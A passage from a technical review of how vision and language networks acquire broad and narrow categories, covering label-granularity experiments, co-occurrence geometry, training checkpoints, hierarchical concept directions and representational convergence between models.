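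Peterson and colleagues studied how training labels affect a network's similarity to people. They compared networks' representations of 120 pictures with people's ratings of how similar each pair was. A network trained on the 1,000 original labels accounted for 38 percent of the variance in the ratings, and one trained on the 308 basic-level labels accounted for 57 percent. When they trained a network on one set of labels and then tuned it with the other, the second set mattered more. The network tuned with basic-level labels accounted for 57 percent of the variance, and the one tuned with the original labels accounted for 41 percent.

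Training on the basic-level labels also produced a division between natural and artificial things, although no label marked it. A superordinate distinction can therefore emerge from basic-level training, as it did in one of Quinn and Johnson's small networks. However, Peterson and colleagues did not train any network on superordinate labels. They also note that a different network, trained only on the original labels, had earlier matched the ratings about equally well, so the low score of 38 percent may be partly due to the particular network they used.

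In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) compared training on superordinate labels with training on basic-level ones. They used 30 basic-level categories, such as *banana* and *van*, grouped into ten superordinate ones, such as *fruit* and *vehicle*. They trained four small convolutional networks, one on only the basic-level labels, one on only the superordinate labels, and two on both sets in opposite orders.

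The network that learned the superordinate labels first was generally the best at recognising pictures with added noise or blur. It also relied most on shape when naming basic-level categories. When it was shown pictures of one object with the texture of another, 59 percent of its answers that matched either the shape or the texture matched the shape, compared with 55 percent for the network trained in the opposite order.

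The evidence from brain recordings is weaker. Across the visual regions tested, the superordinate-first network's similarities correlated at 0.54 with those of three people, compared with 0.50 for both the network trained in the opposite order and the one trained on basic-level labels alone, but these differences were not statistically significant. Only the network that never learned basic-level labels did reliably worse, at 0.42.

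Even that network had learned something about the basic level. A simple classifier trained on its representations identified the 30 basic-level categories with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 87 percent for the network trained on those categories. A network that learns to group lions with gazelles evidently still represents them differently. O'Doherty and colleagues also found both levels at once in the brain activity of two-month-old infants, so the pattern can appear without anyone teaching the narrower categories.

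Another control makes it doubtful that the superordinate labels helped because of their meaning. Ahn and colleagues invented meaningless broad classes, one of which might contain flutes, lemons and lions, and trained a network on these before the basic-level labels. This network sometimes did as well as one that started with real superordinate categories, probably because the mixed classes were still made of whole basic-level categories. A network has to learn a good deal about what each kind of thing looks like to put flutes, lemons and lions in one class and other fruit in another.

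Other studies support training on narrow labels, within limits. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) reports that networks trained on narrow labels were more accurate even when tested only on broad ones. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) reports that the narrow labels must reflect differences that matter for the broad classes, and that extremely narrow labels do harm. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) also reports evidence that training on narrow labels helps networks separate broad classes. These studies measure accuracy, whereas Peterson and colleagues measured similarity to people, and the best labels for one may not be the best for the other.

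*HCL-FF* (Yao, Chen and Kuo, 2026) ordered classes from broad to narrow by network depth instead of training time. The first layers learned to distinguish broad classes and later layers learned progressively narrower ones. Each layer was trained separately, without passing errors back through the network. On CIFAR-100, the method was 17 percentage points more accurate than the previous best of its type, though it also included a second change to the training. The method doesn't imitate ordinary networks, in which Malashin and colleagues found that the top layers were best for broad classes too.

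### Starting with blurred pictures

Blurring images is a different kind of coarseness, because it removes visual detail but leaves the categories unchanged. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) tested whether infants' poor eyesight might help them learn basic-level categories. They trained ResNet-50 on more than 500 such categories and gradually reduced the blur over the first 50 epochs.

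Early blur improved accuracy when the pictures were greyscale, but made little difference when they were in colour. Jinsi and colleagues then trained the greyscale networks further on sharp ImageNet pictures, whose classes they had sorted by hand into basic-level and subordinate categories. The networks that had started with blur did better on both. Since the first stage used only basic-level categories, the experiment can't show whether blur favours superordinate ones.

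The researchers point out that young infants see colour poorly, so greyscale pictures may be more realistic. But colour vision improves faster than sharpness, so for a time infants see a blurred world in colour. The benefit also depended on the details of training, and was less apparent when they used a standard method of adjusting the size of the weight changes.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a later experiment that separated the effects of sharpness, contrast and colour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the networks' reliance on shape was 0.34 after ordinary training and only 0.41 when sharpness alone was gradually increased. Gradually increasing contrast sensitivity had a much larger effect. Blur may therefore be less important than the earlier experiments suggested, although reliance on shape is not the same as accuracy.

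### Training on eight classes

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks only on broad classes. They asked how many classes a network must distinguish before its final representations resemble those of people. They did not study the order in which networks learn categories.

The researchers derived the classes from networks that were already trained. One was CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions. They recorded its representations of all the ImageNet pictures and found the principal components, the directions along which the representations vary most. They split the pictures at the median of the first component to make two classes, split them again along the second to make four, and continued up to 64. CLIP's first component separates natural things from manufactured ones. Its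 second has big cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other, a division not found in any ordinary taxonomy.

They then trained networks from scratch, some on these classes and others on ImageNet's 1,000. They used representational similarity analysis to compare the networks with fMRI recordings from eight people, electrical recordings from two macaques, and 4.7 million human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out.

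Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class networks in their similarity to high-level visual cortex, in both people and monkeys. They agreed with human judgements clearly better than the 1,000-class networks did, and so did networks trained on only two classes derived from CLIP. The eight-class network was closer to human judgements than the 1,000-class network for 82 percent of the 1,854 objects. The researchers found a similar pattern with ResNet-50, a transformer and a fourth type of network. Training with broad classes on 10,000 pictures produced better agreement with the judgements than training with 1,000 classes on about a million.

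The result for the brain depends partly on the measure. In a second analysis, the researchers weighted each network's features separately to predict each voxel's activity. Networks trained on eight broad classes then predicted activity almost as well as the 1,000-class network, and those trained on 32 did equally well. The 1,000-class network seems to contain much the same information about brain activity as the networks trained on broad classes, but with the broad distinctions less prominent.

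Not every set of broad classes works. Mehta and Bonner applied the same procedure to raw pixels and obtained classes based on properties such as brightness. Networks trained on these classes were less similar to high-level visual cortex than an untrained network was. These classes cut across object categories, unlike Ahn and colleagues' mixed classes, which kept all members of a category, such as flutes, in the same class.

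This control makes the source of the other labels important. An eight-class label carries at most three bits of information, but CLIP could supply useful labels only after extensive training, partly on captions that people wrote. So although the new networks start with random weights, the labels they train on carry some of what CLIP learned.

Mehta and Bonner therefore tried two kinds of label that did not come from a trained vision network. For the first, they sorted the ImageNet classes into eight groups according to whether their members are natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. Networks trained on these groups matched the human brain as well as networks trained on 1,000 classes did, and matched the judgements better, although networks trained on CLIP's eight classes did slightly better still. But the researchers chose these three distinctions because they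 were already known to organise the visual cortex, which gave the networks a good chance of resembling it.

The other labels came from higher levels of WordNet. With these, a network needed ten classes to do better than one trained on 1,000 classes on the judgements, and 57 to do better on the brain data. This result is the most relevant to superordinate categories, and it suggests that a few broad classes are not enough unless they follow the right distinctions.

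Malashin and colleagues' results suggest that 1,000-class networks did worse on the judgements partly because their labels push related classes apart. If so, a 1,000-class network might agree with people better in the middle of training than at the end. Mehta and Bonner compared the networks only after 20 epochs, so their experiment doesn't test this.

Infants have no trained network to supply eight labels, but Mehta and Bonner propose that other parts of the brain might provide a similar signal, such as the thalamus, whose connections with the visual cortex are already orderly in newborns. Researchers have not yet tested whether those connections carry information about broad categories.

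## Language models and the statistics of text

Vision networks can learn broad classes from appearance, because animals look more like one another than like trucks. A language model learns only by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, so any taxonomy it acquires must come from how people use words. Writers tend to mention related kinds of things together, which is enough to make broad distinctions stronger than narrow ones in a fully trained model. Much less is known about which distinctions language models learn first.

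### How often related words appear together

WordNet links each noun to its hypernym, so the distance between two nouns is the number of links on the path between them. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, compared this distance with how often words appear near each other. For two words *i* and *j*, they calculated

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)],

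where P_ij is the probability of finding both words in the same short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of finding each one. M is zero if the words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. It is positive if they do so more often, and it cannot exceed 2.

On average, M fell roughly exponentially with distance *d*, with a fitted curve of f(*d*) = 1.967 e^(−1.235*d*). The last column of the table converts the curve's values into how often the words appear together, compared with chance.

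| Distance | Example | f(*d*) | Times as often as chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | bird and bird | 1.967 | 120 |
| 1 | bird and animal | 0.572 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird and fish | 0.166 | 1.18 |
| 3 | bird and plant | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | bird and tree | 0.014 | 1.01 |

These are averages, and particular pairs can differ a good deal. Birds sit in trees, so the real figure for *bird* and *tree* may well be higher. The theory leaves out such differences by assuming that M depends only on distance, is always positive, and falls as distance grows. The main proofs also assume a perfectly regular tree in which every word above the bottom level has two words directly below it.

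### Seven words

Nava and Wyart's example is a hierarchy of seven words. *Organism* is at the top, with *plant* and *animal* below it. *Flower* and *tree* are below *plant*, and *bird* and *fish* are below *animal*.

The values of M for every pair of words form a seven-by-seven table. Multiplying this table by a pattern of weights, one for each word, gives every word a new weight. To find a word's new weight, we multiply each of the seven old weights by the M value between its word and the chosen word, then add the results. The pattern is an eigenvector if every new weight is the same multiple of the old one. This multiple is the eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the pattern. The counting rule for Saxe and colleagues' table of animals and plants was a simple case of the same calculation.

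The bird–fish split gives *bird* a weight of 1, *fish* −1 and every other word 0. The total for *bird* is f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80. The total for every word outside the pair is zero, because each is equally far from *bird* and *fish*. The eigenvalue is therefore 1.80.

For the plant–animal split, the weights are 1 for *plant* and 0.87 for *flower* and *tree*, with the corresponding negative weights on the animal side and 0 for *organism*. The total for *plant* is

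1.967 + 2(0.87 × 0.572) − 0.166 − 2(0.87 × 0.048) = 2.71.

The total for *flower*, 2.36, is 2.71 times its weight of 0.87, so the eigenvalue is 2.71. The five strongest patterns are as follows.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- |
| all seven words, with the same sign | 3.47 |
| *plant*, *flower*, *tree* against *animal*, *bird*, *fish* | 2.71 |
| *bird* against *fish* | 1.80 |
| *flower* against *tree* | 1.80 |
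| mainly *organism* against the four narrowest words | 1.73 |

The words *plant* and *animal* are two links apart, just like *bird* and *fish*. If the tree stopped at *plant* and *animal*, their split would also have an eigenvalue of 1.80. The four words below them strengthen this broad split, raising its eigenvalue to 2.71, because *flower* and *tree* tend to appear near *plant* and not near *animal*.

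Nava and Wyart proved that this holds for any regular tree of this kind. The calculation for a small branch is part of the calculation for a larger one, and adding words to a split never lowers its largest eigenvalue. The strongest pattern for a broad split is therefore always at least as strong as that of a narrower split. Real taxonomies are lopsided, however, so a narrow class with many well-known members could have a stronger pattern than a broad class with few.

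### From word counts to language models

The theory applies most directly to word2vec, an older method that represents each word by a vector (a list of numbers) learned from the words around it. Earlier work had shown that these vectors can be calculated from the strongest eigenvectors of the table of M values, and Nava and Wyart calculated theirs this way. For each starting word, they sampled up to 5,000 regular trees of 15 words from WordNet, then compared the strongest patterns in the vectors with those the fitted curve predicts. The two matched much more closely than they did after the words were shuffled, for trees beginning with *organism*, with *cognition* and with many other words.

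This shows that real word counts are regular enough for the taxonomy to remain detectable despite the noise. It provides little evidence about learning, because the researchers calculated the vectors from the same counts that the theory describes.

Their test on Gemma 2B, a small language model, is more informative. The model has an output vector for each token, which it combines with the state of its last layer to score how likely that token is to come next. After standardising these vectors, Nava and Wyart found the same kind of pattern. In the seven-word tree, the first mode gave all the words the same sign, the second separated plants from animals, and the next two made the narrower splits. Gemma's developers did not give it a table of word counts, so it must have learned the structure by predicting text.

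The tests covered only nouns that are single tokens in Gemma and have one clear meaning in the set. Nava and Wyart say they have no theory of how transformers, the type of network used for modern language models, acquire this structure during training.

Closeness in co-occurrence statistics alone also does not indicate which of two words is more general, because *bird* is as close to *animal* as *animal* is to *bird*. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tested whether classifiers could recover this direction from language models. The classifiers favoured pairs with the broader word first, such as *animal* and *dog*, over the same pairs in reverse order. A model can evidently place *dog* near *animal* without a balanced representation of which one includes the other.

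### Strong patterns and early ones

An eigenvalue measures how prominent a distinction is in the final vectors, not when the distinction appeared. A model could learn to separate birds from fish first and only later make the plant–animal division stronger than the bird–fish one.

In Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, stronger modes are learned first, because the time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its singular value. If the plant–animal and bird–fish splits were modes of such a network, with strengths of 2.71 and 1.80, the bird–fish split would take about one and a half times as long to learn. But language models are not linear, and they minimise a different error.

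Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, brought the theory closer to language models. They analysed a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, meaning the words that come before a given word. An entry is 1 if the row's word ever follows the column's context in the training text, and 0 otherwise. They then subtracted each column's average from its entries and broke the table into modes.

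Zhao and Thrampoulidis proved that a simplified model learns the modes with larger singular values first. The proof treats the vectors for words and contexts as freely adjustable, which makes the problem equivalent to Saxe and colleagues' network. It also assumes squared error, whereas language models minimise cross-entropy, which depends on the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token. Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed the same order in simulations with cross-entropy but could not prove it.

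They also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The subjects included eight animals, such as *dog*, *eagle* and *shark*, and several plants. Some attributes fit every animal or every plant, while others fit only a few. By epoch 20, the transformer had learned which sentences could end with any animal and which with any plant. Between epochs 40 and 200, it learned narrower classes, such as organisms that live in water or reproduce with pollen.

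This result matches the Rumelhart network's, but in a model that predicts words. It has the same weakness, because the researchers chose the attributes. None of the narrower classes is a basic-level category either, since *dog* is a single word in these sentences rather than a class that includes poodles and terriers.

Frequency alone can produce a similar order. In another experiment, two classes appeared in many contexts and two others appeared in only one. The model separated the common classes first and then gradually recognised the rare ones, even though none of the classes was a subcategory of another.

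The strongest modes in ordinary text may mostly reflect grammar rather than kinds of thing. Zhao and Thrampoulidis took 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from a collection of simple stories, and did the same with text from Wikipedia. Individual modes were hard to interpret, but combinations of the strongest five to seven corresponded to groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names, prepositions, months and numbers. The researchers attribute the mainly grammatical groups to the small amount of data and the short contexts, and they found richer groups of meanings in GPT-2, an older language model. But they examined GPT-2 only after training, so they did not observe the order in which it learned these groups. A language model may learn from coarse to fine and still separate nouns from verbs long before it separates animals from plants.

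### Following concepts through training

Evidence about the order in which real language models learn categories has to come from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Much of it comes from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released many checkpoints from 143,000 steps of training.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tracked Pythia's output vectors during training, the kind of vector that Nava and Wyart examined in Gemma. For each of 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, they trained a classifier to tell from a word's output vector whether the word belonged to the category. In the 160-million-weight version of Pythia, median accuracy rose from 50 percent (chance) to 87 percent by the end of training. All 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through. In the billion-weight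 version, the median category became decodable at step 512.

Pythia acquires broad word classes very early. He et al. did not test narrower nouns such as *dog* or *chair*, which might have been decodable just as early.

Their study also shows that a model's answers can mislead about when it learned a distinction. They gave Pythia the words "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether it preferred *are* or *is* as the next word. At step 1,000, the billion-weight model preferred the wrong verb, *is*. When they combined the same internal state with the output vectors from the end of training, the preference switched to *are*. In the largest Pythia model they studied, a classifier could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly from the internal state at step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. A model can therefore encode a distinction before its answers reflect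 it, much as a child can have a category before saying its name.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for an even earlier sign of learning. At 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, they found the directions in the internal representations that a classifier uses to identify a concept, and measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to changes in those directions. In an invented example, the directions make up 2 percent of the dimensions but account for 8 percent of the sensitivity. This is four times the share expected by chance, so the directions score log₂ 4 = 2. If directions for randomly assigned labels score 0.5, the difference of 1.5 is the "Concept Energy".

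One of the 12 concepts was the broad class of a noun, and the others included parts of speech and named entities. Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in the classifier's performance for 11 concepts in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. But when the researchers instead used the point at which half of the total energy had accumulated, that point came first for only four concepts in each model. Both comparisons are between two signs of learning the same concept, so they don't show whether models learn *animal* before *dog*.

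Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found development that seems to go in the opposite direction, from narrow to broad. They studied subject–verb agreement in three models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They used a crosscoder, which represents the internal activity of several checkpoints with one shared set of features, to see when each feature appears or fades. They selected the features that most affected the choice between a correct and an incorrect verb, and interpreted them by reading the text that activated them most.

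After a billion tokens of training, important features in Pythia responded to particular pieces of words, such as *-ans* in *vans*, or to the noun *woman*. After four billion, one responded to plural nouns that refer to people. By the end of training, some responded to prepositions and others to nouns formed from verbs, such as *reactions*. In BLOOM, features shared between languages gradually replaced features for single languages.

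This is consistent with the early appearance of broad classes. A billion tokens is roughly step 500 in Pythia's training, when He and colleagues could already decode about half of their broad categories from the output vectors of a model of the same size. Pythia apparently grouped words by meaning in one part of the network while still relying on word-specific cues for agreement in another. Bayazit and colleagues chose features for their effect on grammar, so they would not have seen a division between animals and plants unless it affected verb agreement.

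None of these studies compared superordinate with basic-level nouns. To do so, researchers would first have to define what it means for a language model to learn *dog*. The tokens for *dog* and *cat* are distinct inputs from the start, like the items in the Rumelhart network. Researchers could test when the model starts to use the two words differently, or when it starts to treat *poodle* and *terrier* alike. They would also need to match the words for frequency, since *dog* is far more common than *terrier*, and to examine the model's internal states as well as its answers.

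### Right angles between concepts

A fully trained model's taxonomy might reflect how the model uses concepts, not just how often words appear together. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal states. Moving the model's state in that direction should make the concept more likely in the output without affecting unrelated concepts. For example, changing *bird* to *fish* should not affect how likely the output is to be an animal.

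This requirement implies a right angle between the vector for a category and the step from that category to a subcategory. Suppose the vector for *animal* is (1, 0), for *bird* (1, 1) and for *fish* (1, −1). The first number represents being an animal and the second the kind of animal, so going from *bird* to *fish* changes only the second number. The step from *animal* to *bird* is (0, 1), which is at right angles to the *animal* vector. Park and colleagues proved that hierarchical concepts must have this right angle if their assumptions about directions hold, and found it approximately in Gemma for 957 WordNet concepts. They later reported similar results for Meta's LLaMA-3.

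The blog post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* repeats the analysis with kinds of emotion and with groups of random words. It reports right angles even for the random groups, one of which contained *toaster*, *penguin* and *submarine*. *Joy* and *sadness* also came out at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The post attributes this to the number of dimensions, since two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

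That can't be the whole explanation. If two vectors of equal length are at right angles, the step from one to the other has a cosine of −0.71 with the first, so it isn't at right angles to either of them. A simpler reason is that the vector for a broad class comes from the words of the narrower classes within it. If it were their average, the steps from the broad class to the narrower ones would add up to zero, and any positive and negative departures from a right angle would balance.

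In the seven-word tree, with vectors calculated from the fitted curve, the step from the word *animal* to *bird* has a cosine of −0.60 with the *animal* vector, far from the 0 of a right angle. If the class of animals is instead represented by the average of the vectors for *animal*, *bird* and *fish*, the cosine is −0.04.

Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimate than a plain average. Nava and Wyart applied the same estimate to Gemma and to vectors calculated from their fitted curve, and found nearly right angles in both. When they paired concepts with the wrong parents, the angles were clearly different. The curve does not describe what a model does with a concept, so nearly right angles are not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies, though they do not rule one out.

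### Editing a concept's parent

Changing models' representations and observing the effect gives better evidence that they use a hierarchy. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, using four models and five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

For a prompt such as "Paris is part of", they calculated how the model's representation of *Paris* in an earlier layer affects its representation of *France* in a later one. They then worked backwards to find a direction in the earlier layer for "part of France". They scored a direction as accurate if it identified the right parent for a new item. To test whether the model used the direction, they subtracted "part of France" from the representation of *Paris*, added "part of Germany", and checked whether the model now gave *Germany* a higher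 probability than *France*. The table gives the proportion of successes for two of the domains.

| Model | Organisms: parent identified | Organisms: parent changed | Places: parent identified | Places: parent changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

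The researchers used only items that the models already placed correctly in a multiple-choice test. They calculated the directions from some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, so the directions that worked for places in Asia and Africa had been calculated from other continents. Random changes of the same size almost never worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, they succeeded in about 0.1 percent of cases across all domains, compared with 56 percent for the calculated directions.

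The low score for Qwen3 14B on organisms shows that a classifier can find a parent category in a model without revealing how the model produces its answer. The directions that changed answers in one domain mostly didn't change them in others, so these models don't seem to have a single direction for "is a kind of".

Sakata and colleagues then tested whether changing only the direct parent also affects the levels above it. After they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, for example, Llama 3.1 8B placed the city in Northern Africa rather than Western Asia, and in Africa rather than Asia. When all three levels should have changed, the country changed in 30 percent of cases, the region in 56 percent and the continent in 63 percent.

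In at least a third of cases, the continent changed when the country did not, so the edit can't have worked only by changing the country and letting the model infer the rest. More likely, it moved the representation into the large region for African places but missed the smaller region for Morocco. Rogers and Patterson use the same idea to explain why patients with semantic dementia can still use *animal* after losing *bird*.

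These experiments show that language models use some of their hierarchical structure, which word counts alone could not establish. The results are compatible with Nava and Wyart's account of where the structure comes from. A city's name appears near its country's name more often than near other countries' names, and a model that learns this pattern by predicting text can then use it to answer questions.

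### Names and infants

All of this structure depends on names, but infants separate animals from furniture before they know either name. If infants and language models both learn broad distinctions first, infants must get that order from another source, such as how animals look and move.

Text also reflects a taxonomy partly because the adults who wrote it already had one. They put *bird* near *animal* when they explain, compare and list things. Infants have to learn their first categories without such text.

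The data for infants and language models could still have the same mathematical form. In the seven-word tree, the plant–animal split is strong because many words support it. Similarly, the split between animals and furniture could be strong for an infant because many sights and movements support it. But a child who sees one dog every day and hardly any other animals has very different evidence from a model that reads about thousands of species.

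## Which levels of category trained systems share

Systems that learn in the same order can still end up with different categories, so researchers compare them after training to find out which categories they share. Vision and language models represent broad distinctions more similarly than fine ones. Many vision models, however, separate categories well but relate very different categories to one another in ways that people don't.

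### When two networks must agree

Two networks that learn from the same data and give the same answers can still differ in how similar they represent two things to be. Suppose a linear network's hidden layer encodes a canary as (1, 1) and a salmon as (1, −1). The output for *move* depends on the first number and the output for *fly* on the second. A second network could double the first number and halve the output weight that uses it without changing any answer. Its patterns would be (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6, compared with 0 in the first network.

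One way to measure similarity is to multiply the patterns number by number and add the results. This gives 1 − 1 = 0 in the first network, so the two animals seem unrelated, and 4 − 1 = 3 in the second, so they seem alike.

Saxe and colleagues proved that if two networks solve the same task with the smallest possible weights, measured by the sum of their squares, they must have the same internal similarities between items. Suppose two weights that multiply each other are both 1. Doubling one and halving the other keeps their product the same but raises the sum of their squares from 2 to 4.25, so the rescaled network no longer meets the condition. The two networks' internal patterns can differ only by a rotation, which changes the activity of individual units but not the similarities between items.

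Training from small random weights comes close to this ideal. In simulations, two networks trained this way represented nearly the same similarities between items, although their individual units responded differently. Two networks trained from large random weights also learned the same answers, but the similarities they represented differed.

Small starting weights also make a linear network learn coarse distinctions before fine ones, so the two results are related. In the earlier four-item example, a network stopped at 3τ already places the canary 84 percent as far from the oak as a finished network does, but only 54 percent as far from the salmon. It therefore gets close to the finished network's separation of plants from animals before it gets close to its separation of birds from fish.

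The theory also shows that comparing outputs gives more weight to broad categories than comparing hidden-layer patterns does. In these minimal networks, the strength of each distinction in the outputs is the square of its strength in the hidden layer. The animal–plant distinction is 1.73 times as strong as the canary–salmon distinction in the hidden layer, but three times as strong in the outputs.

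Other theoretical work also finds that agreement depends on how a system learns and what form its model takes. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studied abstract models that predict how an environment responds to actions. Without restrictions, models that behave the same way can have very different structures. But for the smallest linear models of many environments, a small difference in behaviour produces only a proportionally small difference in structure.

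These results concern systems with the same or nearly the same experience, so they do not explain why a network trained only on photographs should agree with one trained only on text.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on images and networks trained on text converge on similar representations. Photographs and captions both record events in the same world, so a network that models either well enough should come to model that world. The researchers also argued that few representations work well for many tasks, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

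In a comparison of 78 vision models using photographs of places, models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did.

They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten pictures that a vision model represents most similarly to it, and the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to its caption. The score is the proportion of those ten captions that belong to the ten pictures, so four matches give a score of 0.4.

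The scores rose steadily with the language models' ability to predict text, but the highest was only 0.16. This is about 16 times the score expected by chance with 1,024 pairs, yet it means that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched.

CLIP, which was trained on captions as well as pictures, matched the language models most closely. Further training on ImageNet's labels weakened the match, perhaps because training on such labels pushes related classes apart. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that convergence is limited because different senses carry different information. For example, touch can convey shape but not colour.

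### Does agreement grow as models improve?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger models can seem more alike than they are. Larger models have more units per layer, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs, each of which could produce a high score.

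To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and each time reran the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They took a high value from the shuffled scores as a threshold, *c*. A real score *s* below *c* is set to zero, and any other becomes (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where 1 is the maximum score. For example, with a threshold of 0.3, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.29.

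They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all the items at once. Its correlation with the language models' performance fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 afterwards, while the correlation for the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. These figures describe how closely agreement follows performance, not how much agreement there is.

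Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement or exact distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in more than scale, because neighbour overlap depends only on which items are close, whereas CKA also depends on how close they are. For a large-scale measure that ignores distances, the researchers linked all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. Agreement grew with model size on this measure too, but it weakened at both scales when the distances also had to match.

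However, the large-scale measure based on links may mostly repeat a small-scale one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88 percent of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

Shi and colleagues also found that calibration can remove a real trend, because the chance level it subtracts for the best pair of layers varies between models. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration turned a positive trend in CKA with model size (0.68) into a strongly negative one (−0.85). When they instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall arrangements of vision and language models converge. There is stronger evidence that their neighbours increasingly match, at least for small sets of pictures.

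### Near neighbours and narrow categories

"Local" and "global" agreement describe distances within a particular set of items, not narrow and broad categories. Suppose the set contains a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. If two systems both make the salmon the canary's nearest neighbour, they agree about animals. If we add a robin, it should become the canary's nearest neighbour, and the same test now measures agreement about birds.

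Two systems could also pass the second test and share narrow categories, such as bird and fish, without sharing the broader category of animal. Both might place robins near canaries and salmon near trout, while one places the birds near the fish and the other places them near the trees.

Two systems can also share broad categories and have a low global score. In the four-item set, suppose the animal–plant pattern is ten times as strong as each of the two narrower patterns in one system and 1.1 times as strong in the other. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both systems, and both group the animals together. But their CKA is only 0.72, because the distance between the groups differs.

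*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) showed that agreement between vision and language models depends heavily on the set of items used to compare them. In a set of 1,024 pictures, ten neighbours make up about one percent of the set, and even the nearest may not be very similar. With more pictures to choose from, each model finds closer neighbours, but the two models often find different ones. Given a picture of a car, a vision model may find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car in a different pose.

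When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million items, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap fell much less for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models. It was stable between vision and language models when the neighbourhood stayed at one percent of the set. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to ten neighbours covering shorter distances in a larger set. This explanation is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' main claim that pictures and text share coarse structure but not fine structure.

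However, "coarse" here can still be quite narrow. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. One percent of its pictures is equivalent to ten classes, so the one percent nearest to a bulldog could all be dogs. Agreement at that scale might reflect a shared category as narrow as *dog*, or even a group of similar breeds, and not only one as broad as *animal*.

Koepke and colleagues also used ImageNet's labels to separate models' agreement about classes from their agreement about pictures within a class. They gave language models captions of about 500 words for the pictures and calculated rank correlations between the models' similarities. With one average pattern for each class, the correlation between vision and language models was 0.79, which is 84 percent of the 0.94 correlation between the least similar pair of vision models. For pictures within a single class, the corresponding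 percentage was 77 to 85.

These percentages suggest a smaller contrast between coarse and fine levels than the experiment with 15 million pictures does. The levels compared are also unusual. The first comparison includes the difference between two breeds of dog, and the second concerns differences between individual bulldogs, so neither isolates the difference between *animal* and *dog*.

The clearest sign that vision and language models share a broad layout comes from breaking the similarities into modes. The correlation between the two kinds of model was 0.75 with only the three strongest modes and fell to 0.55 when the weaker modes were added. The weaker modes were consistent within each model, so they were not just noise, but their arrangement differed between vision and language models.

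### Matching pictures and text without pairs

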